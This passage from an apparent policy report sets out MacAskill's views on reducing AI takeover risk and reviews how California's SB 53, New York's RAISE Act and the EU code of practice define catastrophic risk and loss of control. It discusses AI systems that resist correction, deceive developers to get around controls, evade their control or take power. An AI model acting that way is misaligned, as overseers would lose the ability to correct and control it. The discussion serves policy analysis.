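| Rights for AI systems | Could reduce or increase the chance of takeover | Potentially enormous value if AI systems can suffer or flourish | Protection from suffering is compatible with human influence; votes and property may reduce it | Depends on the right |
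| Improving outcomes if control is lost | No value unless it prevents the loss from being a catastrophe | Support, especially if loss is likely | Support mainly if it keeps a way back | Conflict |

An analyst who counted only extinction would disagree with several entries in the endpoint column. They would see no benefit in preventing a permanent dictatorship that kept everyone alive, but great benefit in making a hostile AI system more willing to spare people.

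#### Slowing down

Slowing AI development has broad support, but delay can also add risk. If other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and advanced AI would end them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. To lower the overall risk, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that. Under a transition model, it would also achieve little if people spent those ten years becoming more dependent on the AI they already had.

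MacAskill sees some hope that countries could agree to slow down. The United States and China can each gain by going fast if the other goes slowly. But leaders of both countries might dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because it could easily sweep them from power. He also thinks each country would probably find out if the other sped up and could respond in kind, which makes cooperation easier to maintain. They could limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. They could also require people to supervise work done by robots, which would preserve human roles as well.

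#### Central control

A large lead over rivals makes it easier for a country or project to slow down, but also to seize power. MacAskill thinks whoever controls the first superintelligence might become something like a world government, even without planning to.

Endpoint and trajectory models can lead to opposite recommendations. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with an example called Strong World Government. Suppose a single authority over AI would raise $P$ from 0.80 to 0.85 but entrench its rulers, making every surviving future worse. If $K$ starts at 0.3 and $D$ is 0.02, the authority is worth having only if it lowers $K$ by less than about 5.5%. If it instead raised $P$ from 0.20 to 0.25, the limit would be about 19%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely therefore has more reason to accept entrenched rulers, which gives would-be rulers an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

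The conflict is less severe if a project can be both centralized and shared. MacAskill considers a coalition of democratic countries, a fully global project, or a single country that divides power among several companies and has strong protections against a coup. He also points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to the chip supply chain, so they could bargain with whichever country leads. He thinks sharing should appeal to the leader too, since 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. But strengthening more countries could intensify an arms race, and a coalition might protect its members from one another while ignoring everyone else.

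Space industry could concentrate power without a coup or a war. Because so little of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, the first country or company to collect a large share of it could outgrow all the others. MacAskill suggests agreeing in advance that nobody may do this without international consent. Such a rule might meet little opposition today, because most governments don't expect large-scale space industry for decades. But for the same reason, they may not take the issue seriously enough to write a rule that would hold once someone could collect that much energy.

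#### Obedient AI and good AI

Technical alignment can mean that an AI system wants to do good, which MacAskill calls value-alignment, or that it accepts correction from humans even when it disagrees, which is known as corrigibility. It can also mean that developers can keep the system from doing harm even if it tries, for example by having other AI systems monitor it.

If preventing a takeover is all that matters, corrigibility and monitoring look most important. MacAskill thinks value-alignment deserves more attention if one also cares how good the future will be. An AI adviser with good values could push back against a selfish president, as an honest human adviser would, and if AI did take over, its values would determine what it did next.

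MacAskill would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and to try to find out what is good. A system that reasons about morality in a slightly mistaken way can correct its mistakes, whereas one with slightly mistaken values will probably try to preserve them. But a system that acts on its own moral conclusions may resist being corrected, so he accepts that there could be major trade-offs with corrigibility. He also expects companies to prefer models that give predictable and uncontroversial answers.

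A transition model favours corrigibility here, but who may correct the system also matters. A system that obeys only its owner protects the owner's influence. More people would keep some influence if a court could stop the system or the public could change its instructions.

#### Human roles

Only some jobs give people leverage over their government. Reserving restaurant work for humans might protect incomes and companionship, but a government could ignore a strike by waiters. It would find it much harder to ignore soldiers, judges or electrical engineers who refused to cooperate. If preserving human roles is expensive, a country could start with jobs in which people could stop something important by refusing to work.

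Preserving even these roles could be dangerous. If human approval makes a missile defence system too slow, requiring it could lead to the catastrophe that an endpoint model is meant to prevent. A possible compromise is to let AI make the few decisions that must be made within seconds, while people keep control over budgets, appointments and the rules under which the system fires. That would work only if those people understood the system well enough to change it.

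#### Temporary decisions

*Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes between postponing a lock-in and improving what society locks in. An expiry clause can postpone a lock-in by requiring people to reapprove a law or institution after a fixed period. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with temporary agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

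Expiry is dangerous when a rule is meant to prevent extinction. If countries must renew a weapons ban every 20 years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the ban has only a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. Countries could make the ban permanent and put an expiry date only on the powers of the institution that enforces it. MacAskill also warns that rivals might spend huge amounts competing for influence just before a renewal. A renewal vote preserves little control if the institution has become so powerful that nobody dares vote against it.

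#### Rights for AI systems

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so early decisions about their rights could affect far more lives than any decision about humans. He also thinks some rights could improve safety, because AI systems that could own property and earn money would have less to gain from a takeover, and companies that had to pay them might develop AI more slowly. But he thinks giving AI systems too many rights too early could make a loss of control more likely.

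These effects come from different rights. A ban on making AI systems suffer takes almost no influence from people. Rights to wages and property would shift income from people to AI systems, and voting rights could soon make humans a minority of voters. A government could therefore protect AI systems from suffering now and decide on property and votes later, preferably with an expiry date on whatever it decides. But if AI systems' lives were as valuable as ours, the delay would be a serious injustice to them.

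#### If prevention fails

Some work on AI systems' values could help even if AI takes over. MacAskill suggests that an AI system that cared about people to some degree might take power without violence and leave humans a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it controlled everything beyond. It might also fill the rest of the universe with good lives, or at least avoid creating terrible ones. He mentions research into which personality traits developers can influence in AI systems, and into which traits would be best if the systems turned out to be misaligned.

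He also sees a limit to this hope, because developers who had failed so badly that AI took over would probably also have failed to give it decent goals. A milder fallback could also make people more willing to take risks. In the original example, raising $D$ from 0.02 to 0.07 is worth 0.01, but a fall of only about four points in $P$ would cancel the benefit. The work is still worth doing if it takes little away from prevention. A transition model suggests aiming for an AI system that would return power to humans when they asked, rather than one that would only keep them comfortable.

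### Laws that count deaths and damage

The rules governments have written so far mostly resemble endpoint models, although their endpoints are far smaller than human extinction. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a "single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

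- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment replaced this with California's definition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to report critical safety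 incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Both states use "loss of control" to mean losing control of a model. A developer has to report an incident under that clause only if it causes death or bodily injury. If agents repeated July's attack on Hugging Face and nobody was hurt, the clause wouldn't apply. Another clause might, because developers also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if it harms no one. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of what the law defines as a catastrophe.

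The European Union's approach is broader. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies that follow it to assess four risks every time: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must consider wider risks, including those to fundamental rights and societal well-being, and gives harm to democratic processes as an example.

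A company could use these categories to report that its models were making citizens or legislators less able to govern themselves, but it would have to decide itself whether the risk was acceptable. It may also know little about the problem, because people can lose influence through the choices of thousands of banks, ministries and newspapers. The safety chapter of the European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to model providers and not to AI systems, though it asks providers to consider the software that others may build with their models.

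AI companies also set thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such frameworks and to describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company could add a threshold for loss of human influence, but the law doesn't require it to.

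#### Could these thresholds detect a gradual loss of influence?

Humans could lose influence peacefully without triggering any of the numerical tests. If AI systems gradually took over a country's economy and government while making everyone healthier and richer, deaths and property damage might fall every year. The tests also miss harm that accumulates through small failures. A thousand failures that each caused $10 million in damage would cost $10 billion in total, yet none would come close to the $1 billion threshold.

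The requirement that a model misbehave is just as limiting. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which AI systems can do exactly what their users ask and break no laws. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so its definition would not cover a lawful decision to replace most federal officials with AI, even if nobody could later reverse it.

These thresholds still suit their purpose. A company needs to know when it has to file a report, and a court can count deaths much more easily than measure influence. A law against reducing "human influence" might apply to almost any useful machine, or give regulators so much discretion that the regulators themselves became a danger. Developers are also poorly placed to judge how much a country depends on AI.

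Lawmakers could instead regulate the conditions that make a loss hard to reverse, much as bank regulators require reserves before any bank has failed. They could, for example, require a ministry to show each year that it can still run essential services without a particular AI system, or forbid it from automating a decision that no official has the power to reverse. These duties would fall mainly on the institutions that use AI, so they may belong in administrative, labour or constitutional law more than in laws about AI developers.

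From 2028, the office that enforces New York's law will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to any part of the law, including wider definitions. California's Department of Technology must also review definitions every year, but only those of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of a catastrophe.
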